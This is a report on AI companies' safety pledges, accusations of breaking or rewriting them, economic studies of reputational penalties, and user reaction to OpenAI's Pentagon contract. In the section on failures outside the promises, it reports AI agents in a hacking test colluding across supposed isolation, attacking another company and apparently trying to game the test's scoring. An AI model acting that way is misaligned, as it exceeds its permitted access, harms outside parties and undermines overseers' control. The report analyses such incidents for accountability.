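# What AI developers lose with users, customers, investors and staff when accused of breaking safety pledges

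## The pledges and the accusations

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have made safety pledges, which are public promises about safety that no law required. They have promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, publish what they find, guard the models against theft and, in some cases, stop development if they cannot make a model safe. Critics have accused most of them of breaking or weakening at least one of these promises.

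Few of these pledges had a regulator, a fine or a contract behind them. Reputation is supposed to hold companies to their word, because a developer that breaks a pledge is expected to lose users, business customers, investors or staff. Testing whether it does requires first establishing what each company promised and whether it broke the promise, and breaches are harder to establish than headlines suggest.

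### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024; xAI is not among the signatories. The companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to bring out its dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, research societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. The sixth commitment, which matters most for the later accusations, was to publish a report on every significant new model release that the commitments cover, including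 the safety tests the company ran.

The July text defines models "within scope" as those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", for which it gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If that frontier stays where it was in July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every later flagship, but if it moves, a company owes a report only when it takes the lead. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that for the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The text sets no deadline for the reports, and the companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

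On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations, including xAI, signed at the start, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than the White House document. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which was held in France in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. The text also lets them change their approaches, which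 "may evolve" provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, Google its Frontier Safety Framework and xAI its Risk Management Framework. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the structure they share, in which the company sets tiers of risk and commits to safeguards once a model reaches a tier. Under its framework, for instance, OpenAI will not release a model it rates "high" in a risk area until it has put safeguards in place, Fortune (2026) reported. Each company writes its own tiers, runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached a tier. Gallagher, who wrote the description of the shared structure, works for the Midas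 Project, a watchdog group that made several of the accusations below, so that description comes from an accuser.

By 2026 the frameworks were no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, and forbids misleading statements about compliance, according to Fortune (2026). A developer can still keep a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulation, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary statement of best practice. Gallagher considers the compliance document much less substantial than the voluntary policy because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

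### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House created no mechanism to monitor its commitments. Wang and colleagues tried to check them from outside. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had made public by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately judged each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

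The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers give the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% matches their company scores. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated media, at 92.2%, though many got those points by default because they make no audio or image models.

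These figures don't measure how often companies kept their promises. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document from the company, but companies had promised to publish one only under the sixth commitment, and they have decent reasons not to disclose how they guard model weights. A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company also did something that undermined them. Meta, for example, earned its point on protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

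The study also excluded leaks and journalism so that companies would control their own scores. This is why OpenAI can rank first and still face more of the accusations below than any other developer. The study shows that, well over a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider could find public evidence for only about half of what they had promised.

### Breach, rewrite or safety failure

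The accusations cover three kinds of conduct, which critics often put on one list of broken promises. In a breach, a company fails to do what a promise in force requires. In a rewrite, it withdraws or softens a promise before it has to give something up to keep it. In a safety failure, its product does harm or its safeguards fail, but no pledge had ruled that out. A safety failure can do far more harm than a breach, but it is weaker evidence that the company's promises can't be trusted.

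| Case | Date | Pledge | Accusation | Company's reply | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, compute for superalignment | Promise July 2023, accusation May 2024 | 20% of the compute it had secured, over four years | The team never received anything close to it | The promise stands and covers safety work across the company | Alleged breach, unproven |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | A public report on significant new models | Release without a system card | GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model | Alleged breach, depends on scope |
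| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March–April 2025 | The same | Model card came weeks after the public could use the model | The first release was experimental | Alleged breach, on timing |
| xAI, safety framework | February–August 2025 | A framework by the summit in France | A draft full of placeholders, then six months' delay | Published a fuller version in August | Breach |
| xAI, Grok images | December 2025–January 2026 | None that covers the case | Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Restricted the image tool | Safety failure |
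| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Safeguards before release of a "high"-risk model | No safeguards against misalignment | The framework did not require them here; its wording is ambiguous | Alleged breach, well supported |
| Anthropic, pause pledge | February 2026 | To pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | It dropped the promise | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe | Rewrite |
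| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | None against the event itself; safeguards for internal use | Its agents broke into another company | Identified its agents as the likely attackers and published a report | Safety failure, with an alleged breach behind it |

### The disputed breaches

OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research left room for interpretation. In *Introducing Superalignment*, posted on 5 July 2023, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The work was to run for four years, centred on a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Less than a year later, both men had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the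 team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised share and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

Five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its 20% pledge. This was the first question in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), from the office of Senator Brian Schatz. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in a post that NDTV reproduced that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

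The original post gives that reading some support, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But the stated purpose in 2023 was superintelligence alignment, and "safety efforts" is a much broader category. No one defined how to count the 20%, either. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or small amounts followed by a large final instalment. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise. Kahn's reporting is good evidence that OpenAI deprived the team it had presented as the promise's main beneficiary of compute. It cannot show how much compute the whole company has used for safety, and OpenAI's replies gave no figure.

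The two cases of missing paperwork involve similar gaps in the wording of the White House pledge. A system card, or model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. That defence holds only if the pledge's scope clause refers to a moving frontier rather than the frontier of July 2023. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. The White House text does not exempt public experimental releases, but it also sets no deadline. Google was therefore late by the pledge's evident purpose, though arguably not by its letter.

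Google had a comparable dispute in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones and was satisfied that the update was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is plausible, but she could not confirm it.

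The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is about when OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project said this rating triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it owes them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals unaided over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

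Gallagher writes that two outside commentators who examined the wording, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in it. More damagingly, she adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If so, the safeguards, on OpenAI's own reading, depend on a condition that the company cannot reliably detect. OpenAI's clarification also arrived together with the model it excuses, which makes it hard to tell apart from a change of the rules. The Midas Project's reading can be the more natural one even if no court or regulator agrees with it, though SB 53 makes this one of the few cases in this report in which a regulator could give an opinion.

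xAI's missed deadline needs much less interpretation. The Seoul commitments called for a framework by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month which consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version only in August. One could argue that a draft is a kind of framework, but signatories had promised to set out thresholds and the procedures for staying below them, and a placeholder does neither.

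In the August version, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 one week later, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control is, if anything, a greater worry in a model that acts on its own.

### Anthropic's rewrite

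Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised that if a model reached a given capability, the company would put matching safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. The old policy had committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem.

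It has therefore split the policy into plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do and recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own, but it has promised to stay in line with them where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. The company will also grade itself on public goals set out in new roadmaps, though it says these goals are not hard commitments.

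Gallagher quotes a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model lacked the relevant capabilities, because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. The point is still serious, because when a promise is too hard to keep, the pressure to avoid triggering it can distort the tests that decide whether it applies.

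The collective-action argument is coherent, but Anthropic could have made it in September 2023, when it published the first version of the policy and already had competitors. The old promise was valuable because it was unconditional, and people who gave the company credit for it had that in mind. Still, Anthropic rewrote the policy openly and gave reasons, as the Seoul exit clause requires, and the pledge not to deploy above the thresholds is among those the clause allows signatories to revise. Anthropic states that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and the rest do not, "has not yet arisen". An outsider cannot fully verify that no pause was due under the old rules, since Anthropic did the measuring. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pause pledges, according to Axios'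 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

### Failures outside the promises

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress or sexualise them. xAI first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Unlike the disputes over documents and thresholds, this case involved immediate harm to identifiable people. But xAI had not signed the White House commitments, and the frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised concern severe risks of a different sort. So although people may well judge xAI more harshly for this than for a late document, they would not be reacting to a broken safety pledge.

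The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is harder to classify. AI agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and on 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). The agents had been taking a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

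OpenAI had made no specific promise that its agents would never attack another company, so the breakout by itself counts as a safety failure rather than a broken pledge. But OpenAI's framework does call for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses powerful models on a large scale internally, and Fortune (2026) reported that month that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented them. The Midas Project had found the same kind of safeguards missing in February. The breakout does not prove that they were absent, because safeguards can fail. But in February OpenAI defended itself by saying that its framework did not require them for that release, and that defence seems hard to apply to some 1,200 agents working together inside the company's own test.

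## How a reputational penalty works and what it has cost firms in other industries

Whether or not OpenAI broke its own framework, the accusation costs the company money only if people who deal with it start to behave differently. The resulting loss is a reputational penalty, which is the profit or value a firm loses because others trust it less. It excludes fines, damages and the cost of repair, since a firm has to pay those however much people trust it. Economists have estimated such penalties since the 1980s for car makers, polluters, banks and firms that committed fraud. They found large penalties in some cases and none in others, depending largely on who the misconduct harmed.

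### From a breach to a loss

A breach hurts a firm only if people learn of it and believe the accusation. The breach must also matter to a counterparty, meaning someone who deals with the firm directly, such as a user, customer, investor, lender, supplier or employee. Finally, the counterparty must have an acceptable alternative and use it, either by leaving or by demanding better terms for staying.

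AI pledges can fail at any of these points. Outsiders often can't see a breach. Nobody outside OpenAI could count the chips its superalignment team received, and the alleged shortfall came out only because people who knew the team's work talked to a reporter. Loose wording also makes an accusation harder to believe. OpenAI answered the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex by reading its framework differently from its critics, and a customer with no time to compare the two readings may reasonably disregard the accusation.

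Whether a breach matters to a customer, investor or employee depends on what they want from the firm. A bank that uses a model to summarise contracts will care a lot if its data leaks, but it may care much less whether the developer published its tests for bioweapons knowledge. Even a bank that does care gains little safety by moving to another developer that has weakened the same pledge. Switching also takes time and money, especially for a business that has built its own software around one company's model.

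Leaving is the most visible response, but many of the people and companies that deal with the firm will stay and ask for better terms. A business customer might want a discount or a right to audit, a lender a higher interest rate, an investor a lower share price and a researcher a higher salary. All of these cost the firm money, so counting only departures understates its losses.

Even when many customers hear of a breach, few may act on it, because some drop out at each step between hearing and acting. Suppose that half of a firm's customers hear of a breach, half of those believe it, half of those care, half of those have an alternative, and half of those switch to it. Then about 3% of customers leave, although 50% heard the news. This is one reason to be careful with opinion polls about AI companies, since a company can face widespread disapproval and lose almost no sales.

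### When breaking a promise pays

A firm that cares only about money will keep a pledge if

d × L > G

Here d is the chance that the breach comes out and people believe it, L is the total loss across all channels if it does, and G is what the firm gains from the breach. A large L won't deter a firm if d is very small or G is very large. The condition has the same form as Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, which Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, applied to companies that sell defective products. They criticised earlier researchers for looking only at the size of the loss after exposure.

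A hypothetical developer has promised to test every new model for three months before release. Skipping the tests once would add $200 million in profit, because the model would reach customers sooner. If people find out and believe it, the developer will lose $150 million of profit from users and $250 million from business customers. It will also pay $60 million more for capital and $40 million more to keep and replace staff, so L is $500 million. The story has a 60% chance of coming out and, if it does, a 50% chance of being believed, so d is 0.3.

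The expected penalty is 0.3 × $500 million, or $150 million, which is less than the $200 million gain, so breaking the promise is profitable. The developer would keep it if L rose from $500 million to above about $667 million, or if d rose from 0.3 to above 0.4. An outside auditor who raised the chance of exposure from 60% to 90% would raise d to 0.45 and the expected penalty to $225 million. The developer would then keep the promise, even though customers cared no more about it than before.

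Most firms are not the single, careful decision-maker that this calculation assumes. The gain may arrive within a quarter and the losses over several years, perhaps after the executive who made the decision has left.

The idea that future profits can secure a promise predates its use in studies of corporate misconduct. Adam Smith suggested that people pay goldsmiths well partly because they have to trust them with gold. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, turned the idea into a model of what could make a seller deliver the quality it had promised if no court would enforce the promise and its managers placed no value on honesty. Buyers in the model can't check quality before they buy, but if the seller cheats one of them, all the others learn of it at no cost and never trust the seller again.

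Even with such well-informed buyers, the seller cheats if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because it then has no future profit to lose. It stays honest only if the price is far enough above cost. In simplified notation, let H be the profit from one period of honest sales, C the profit from one period of cheating, and r the interest rate. Honest sales that continue for ever are worth H / r today. Cheating is worth C / (1 + r), because the profit arrives at the end of the period and then stops. Honesty therefore pays if

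C / H < (1 + r) / r

At an interest rate of 5%, a firm that cheats would have to make more than 21 times the honest profit in a single period to come out ahead.

That depends on every buyer finding out and none coming back. Klein and Leffler note that cheating becomes more tempting if news of it spreads imperfectly, if buyers forget, or if new buyers who don't know the firm's past keep arriving. The AI market is growing fast, so it has many new buyers. They also point out that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the cheat bears only part of the loss. Something similar could happen if a broken pledge makes people distrust AI companies in general.

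Most safety pledges also differ from this model in whom a breach could hurt and who can punish it. In the model, a breach hurts the buyer who received the promise, and that buyer can punish the firm. When a developer promises to hold back an AI model that could help someone make a weapon, the promise mainly protects members of the public, many of whom have never bought anything from the developer. Harm to people who have no dealings with a firm, and so no business to withdraw, is called third-party harm.

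### How economists measure the loss

For companies with publicly traded shares, the usual tool is the event study. Researchers compare a company's share return around a piece of news with the return they would have expected from the market's movement that day. The difference is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the company's return on the day and M is the return of the whole market. β measures how strongly the company's shares normally move with the market, and α is their usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate α and β from an ordinary period before the news. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used the 260 days that ended two days before each announcement. They added up the abnormal returns over three days, from the day before the news, in case some of it had leaked, to the day after.

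Suppose a company worth $50 billion admits to misconduct and its shares fall by 3.0% while the market falls by 0.5%. If β is 1.2 and α is zero, the shares should have fallen by 0.6% anyway. The abnormal return is −2.4%, or a loss of $1.2 billion. If the company has to pay a fine of $150 million and compensation of $50 million, researchers subtract both and attribute the remaining $1 billion to lost reputation.

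Researchers count as "reputation" whatever part of the fall in a company's value is left after subtracting the known costs. Some of that remainder might instead be profit the company loses because it has to stop the misconduct, or the expected cost of lawsuits that nobody has filed yet. Investors also react only to what surprises them. If they had already put a 40% chance on a scandal that costs $1 billion, the company's value falls by only $600 million when the story breaks. Researchers therefore look for cases without earlier rumours, or add up the reactions to each piece of news.

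It is also hard to learn much from a single case. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points from day to day, a fall of 2.4% may be chance. Averaging over dozens of cases removes much of this noise, so economists can estimate the cost of a typical scandal much better than the cost of a particular one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies when critics accused them of breaking safety pledges, so there was no daily share price to study. Researchers can use sales or user numbers instead, but comparing the figures before and after the accusation misleads when the whole market is growing. For example, an accused developer's user count might grow by 8% in the month after the news, while those of similar rivals grow by 15%. If the developer would otherwise have kept pace, the accusation reduced its growth by seven percentage points, even though it gained users.

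Using rivals as the comparison group can make this estimate too high or too low. A user who moves from the accused developer to a rival lowers the developer's growth rate and raises the rival's, so the gap between them overstates the loss. If the scandal puts people off all AI products, the rivals' growth slows too and the gap understates the loss.

### Fraud is expensive, pollution less so

Companies that defraud the people they do business with tend to lose far more than they pay in fines and other legal costs. *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) examined how companies' share values changed after the press first reported that they had allegedly defrauded private parties or were under investigation for it. According to a University of Washington account of the research, the average loss was $60.8 million, and fines, restitution and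 other legal costs explained only 5.5% of it, or about $3.3 million. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost future sales and higher costs.

False accounts produce a similar pattern. In *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) estimated that expected legal penalties made up 8.8% of the loss in a company's value and lost reputation 66.6%. The remaining quarter was roughly the amount by which the false figures had inflated the company's value. That part should not be counted as a penalty, because it only returns the share price to its proper level.

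Polluters also lose market value, but investors seem to price in fines and clean-up costs and very little for lost reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, measured share returns over two days around the first press report of a violation. They collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and compared the losses with the fines documented for 148 of them, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more.

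This result has held up. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and again found no significant reputational penalty. They found none in more recent data either, where the fall in share prices was smaller even though the average legal penalty was higher. (Wehrly worked on both papers, so the replication was not fully independent.)

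The contrast with fraud makes sense if the people who do business with a firm look mainly to their own interests. Customers who learn that a supplier has cheated others have reason to worry that it will cheat them too. If the supplier has polluted a river instead, they still get the same steel at the same price, and the people who live beside the river may not be customers who can stop buying.

### Forty British penalties

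Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides their victims, so it helps to compare wrongs within one system of enforcement, as Armour and colleagues could in Britain. Between 2001 and early 2011, the Financial Services Authority, then the country's financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange normally kept investigations private until they were complete. Investors learned of the misconduct, the fine and any compensation in a single announcement, and British law made it unlikely that they would sue later.

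The researchers began with 341 announcements, 83 of which concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. From those 83, they removed 28 cases where information had come out early, seven where the announcement gave no compensation figure, five where the company had other important news at the same time, and three where the company had changed owners, leaving 40.

In 26 of these 40 cases, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable financial products, running misleading advertisements or telling shareholders important news too late. In the other 14, the victims were third parties, and the offences included weak checks against money laundering and failures to report trades in other companies' shares.

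| Average, as a share of company value | Wrongs to customers or investors (26 cases) | Wrongs to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24%, not significant |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Change in value left after fine and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43%, not significant |

Companies that had wronged customers or investors lost 2.31% of their value on top of what they had to pay, and their share prices did not recover over the next ten days. Companies that had wronged third parties suffered no detectable loss, although their fines were higher on average. Their share prices rose slightly, probably by chance, though Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not found something worse.

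The paper's headline finding is that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but its averages match this only roughly. The total fall in value was about six times the fines and compensation across all 40 cases, and about eight and a half times for wrongs to customers or investors. The contrast between the two groups is more useful than the multiple, because the size of the payment did not predict the reputational loss.

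Armour and colleagues also checked whether investors were simply writing off profits from misconduct that had to stop. Shareholders did not lose more when the misconduct had clearly been profitable, as mis-selling was, than when a company had, say, failed to protect its customers' confidential information, which is evidence against that explanation. Larger companies lost a smaller proportion of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them, though this finding was sensitive to how the researchers handled outliers.

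Only fourteen cases involved third parties, and seven of those were failures to report transactions, whose victims would be hard to identify. These cases alone are not enough to conclude that investors ignore serious harm to strangers. But when the researchers put most of the excluded cases back, raising the total to 80, the average effect of third-party wrongs stayed close to zero. The fall after wrongs to customers or investors shrank to 1.32% in this larger and messier sample. Together with the environmental studies, where the harm was more tangible, this is fairly strong evidence that markets punish firms mainly for hurting the people who trade with them.

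The size of the penalty is less certain than its direction. A large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had, according to Armour and colleagues, who think this may be because the study included less serious cases.

### The disputed penalty for car recalls

A defective car endangers its buyer, so a recall ought to bring a large reputational penalty. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) estimated that a car maker's value fell by about twelve times the direct cost of a recall. They concluded that shareholders' losses were enough to deter companies from making dangerous products.

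Others soon questioned this. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reclassified the data and defined cleaner periods around each recall to correct problems with the original method. Bromiley and Marcus then built their own sample from the *Wall Street Journal*. They found 147 major recalls by the four big American manufacturers in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, and kept the 91 for which the newspaper had reported no earlier hint. On average, share prices regained most of the loss about a week after the announcement.

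The rebound may be an anomaly, according to the paper, and the British penalties produced nothing like it. But the paper's sample also gives reason to doubt that the market penalty is steady. The losses fell mainly on Chrysler, which was vulnerable at the time, and in 1977 and 1978, when the American road-safety regulator enforced the law so vigorously that manufacturers recalled more cars than they produced. Losses may have been larger in those years because an active regulator makes bad news more credible, or because investors expected more recalls and higher repair bills, in which case the loss was not mainly reputational.

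Bromiley and Marcus suggest that even a large average penalty might not influence managers, because managers see individual cases and rarely calculate averages. They cite an earlier study of alleged bribery, fraud and illegal political donations, in which share prices rose in more than 40% of the cases. A financial officer at Ford noticed that the company's shares fell on the day it was acquitted in a trial over the Ford Pinto, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and a dividend cut. He concluded that the stock market was an unreliable guide to the company's performance. A manager deciding whether to fix a fuel tank may never consider a penalty that appears only when economists average 91 recalls.

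A more recent paper, Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, estimates that reputation accounts for 8.3% of firm value. In the model he fitted, a recall leads buyers to infer that the firm has made too little effort. Its price and value then drop and recover gradually until the next defect. If the estimate is right, a firm that lost its whole reputation would still keep more than nine-tenths of its value, but the figure comes from a model of recalls and could be very different for AI developers.

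### What this predicts for AI developers

If AI developers resemble these firms, they will suffer a large reputational penalty when a breach hurts their users or clients, and a small one when outsiders bear the risk. A developer that leaks its customers' conversations, or whose agent destroys a client's files, would probably lose much more business than one that skips a test for bioweapons knowledge, even though skipping the test could lead to far greater harm.

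This suggests a weaker penalty for breaking most of the pledges that critics say developers have broken, because those pledges are mainly meant to protect the public. It should also limit the penalty for some safety failures. The people whose photographs Grok altered need not have been xAI customers, and the attack by OpenAI's agents first harmed another company. OpenAI's promise of computing power is different, because the researchers who were supposed to use it worked for OpenAI. They were counterparties with a direct interest in the promise, so one would expect staff to react more strongly than users.

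Harm to outsiders can still affect the decisions of people who deal with a company. A customer may suspect that a developer that breaks one promise will break others, including promises about the customer's own data. People may also refuse on principle to buy from a company that endangers others. But customers of polluting companies could have reasoned the same way, and if they did, it had no measurable effect on average.

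An AI developer's customers also belong to the public that a dangerous model would threaten, which gives them a reason to care about safety but not much reason to leave. A single user who cancels a subscription loses a useful product and makes almost no difference to the risk. A large client or a senior researcher has more influence, and might expect a departure to change what the developer does.

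The British figures may also be too high for AI developers, even where customers are the victims. They measure the reaction after an official body had established misconduct and published its finding. When a watchdog makes an accusation and the company disputes it, d is lower, and some counterparties will wait for a verdict that is never issued.

Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* gives the standard economic view that the expected total penalty for an illegal act should equal the harm it does to society, so legal penalties must be larger where reputational ones are small. In a column for the economic policy site VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo likewise argue that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs to third parties than for wrongs to customers or investors. The British regulators in their study had done the reverse. Companies paid an average of 0.31% of their value in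 fines and compensation when they had wronged customers or investors, and 0.19% when they had wronged third parties.

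## Whether users leave

Users can leave an AI developer more easily than any other group it deals with. They sign no long contract, most pay nothing, and several rivals offer much the same chatbot. *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (Mehta, 2026) reports that only 13% of users pay even at Anthropic, which converts a larger share of its users into subscribers than any rival. If a damaged reputation drives anyone away, it should drive away users. The largest user revolt so far began at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI accepted a military contract whose terms Anthropic had just refused.

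### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic's Claude had been the only chatbot approved for classified US military systems. The company did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit Claude's use for "all lawful purposes" and how chief executive Dario Amodei refused. On Friday 27 February the government ended its contract with Anthropic and ordered its agencies to phase out Claude.

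Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply its own models for the Pentagon's classified network. He had earlier supported Anthropic's position, and he said that OpenAI's agreement contained the same limits on surveillance and weapons. By Monday he was apologising for the timing. He wrote that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy" in a post quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

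This is only a partial test of what happens when a developer breaks a safety pledge. OpenAI's White House and Seoul promises covered testing, disclosure and risk thresholds, and did not rule out military work. Some critics doubted that the contract's limits would hold, which is close to an accusation of bad faith. Others objected to the Trump administration or to the war it was starting in Iran.

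The dispute also affected users more directly than most safety pledges do, because a surveillance programme could watch Americans who use ChatGPT. It should therefore drive away more users than a late model card would, so the revolt gives a rough upper limit on how many users a developer might lose when accused of breaking a safety pledge.

### What the uninstall figures measure

Most news outlets repeated numbers from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app downloads and usage. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Downloads fell by 13% that day and by another 5% on Sunday. One-star reviews rose by 775% on Saturday, while Claude took first place in Apple's US App Store, where it had ranked 124th a month earlier.

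A 295% rise means that almost four times as many people removed the app on Saturday as on Friday. Lee doesn't say how many people removed it on Friday, so readers can't work out the number of lost users from her percentage. If 20,000 people removed it on Friday, there were 59,000 extra uninstalls on Saturday, and if 200,000 did, there were 590,000. Someone who deleted the app may also still use ChatGPT in a browser, or may not have opened the app for months.

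Lee compares the 295% with a "9% DoD uninstall rate" (day over day) over the previous 30 days. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* took this to mean that an average of 9% of users deleted ChatGPT every day. At that rate, only about 6% of users would be left after a month. Singh (2026), in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*, instead called it the average daily growth in uninstalls. This is closer to Lee's wording, but if uninstalls grew 9% every day, they would multiply by 13 in a month.

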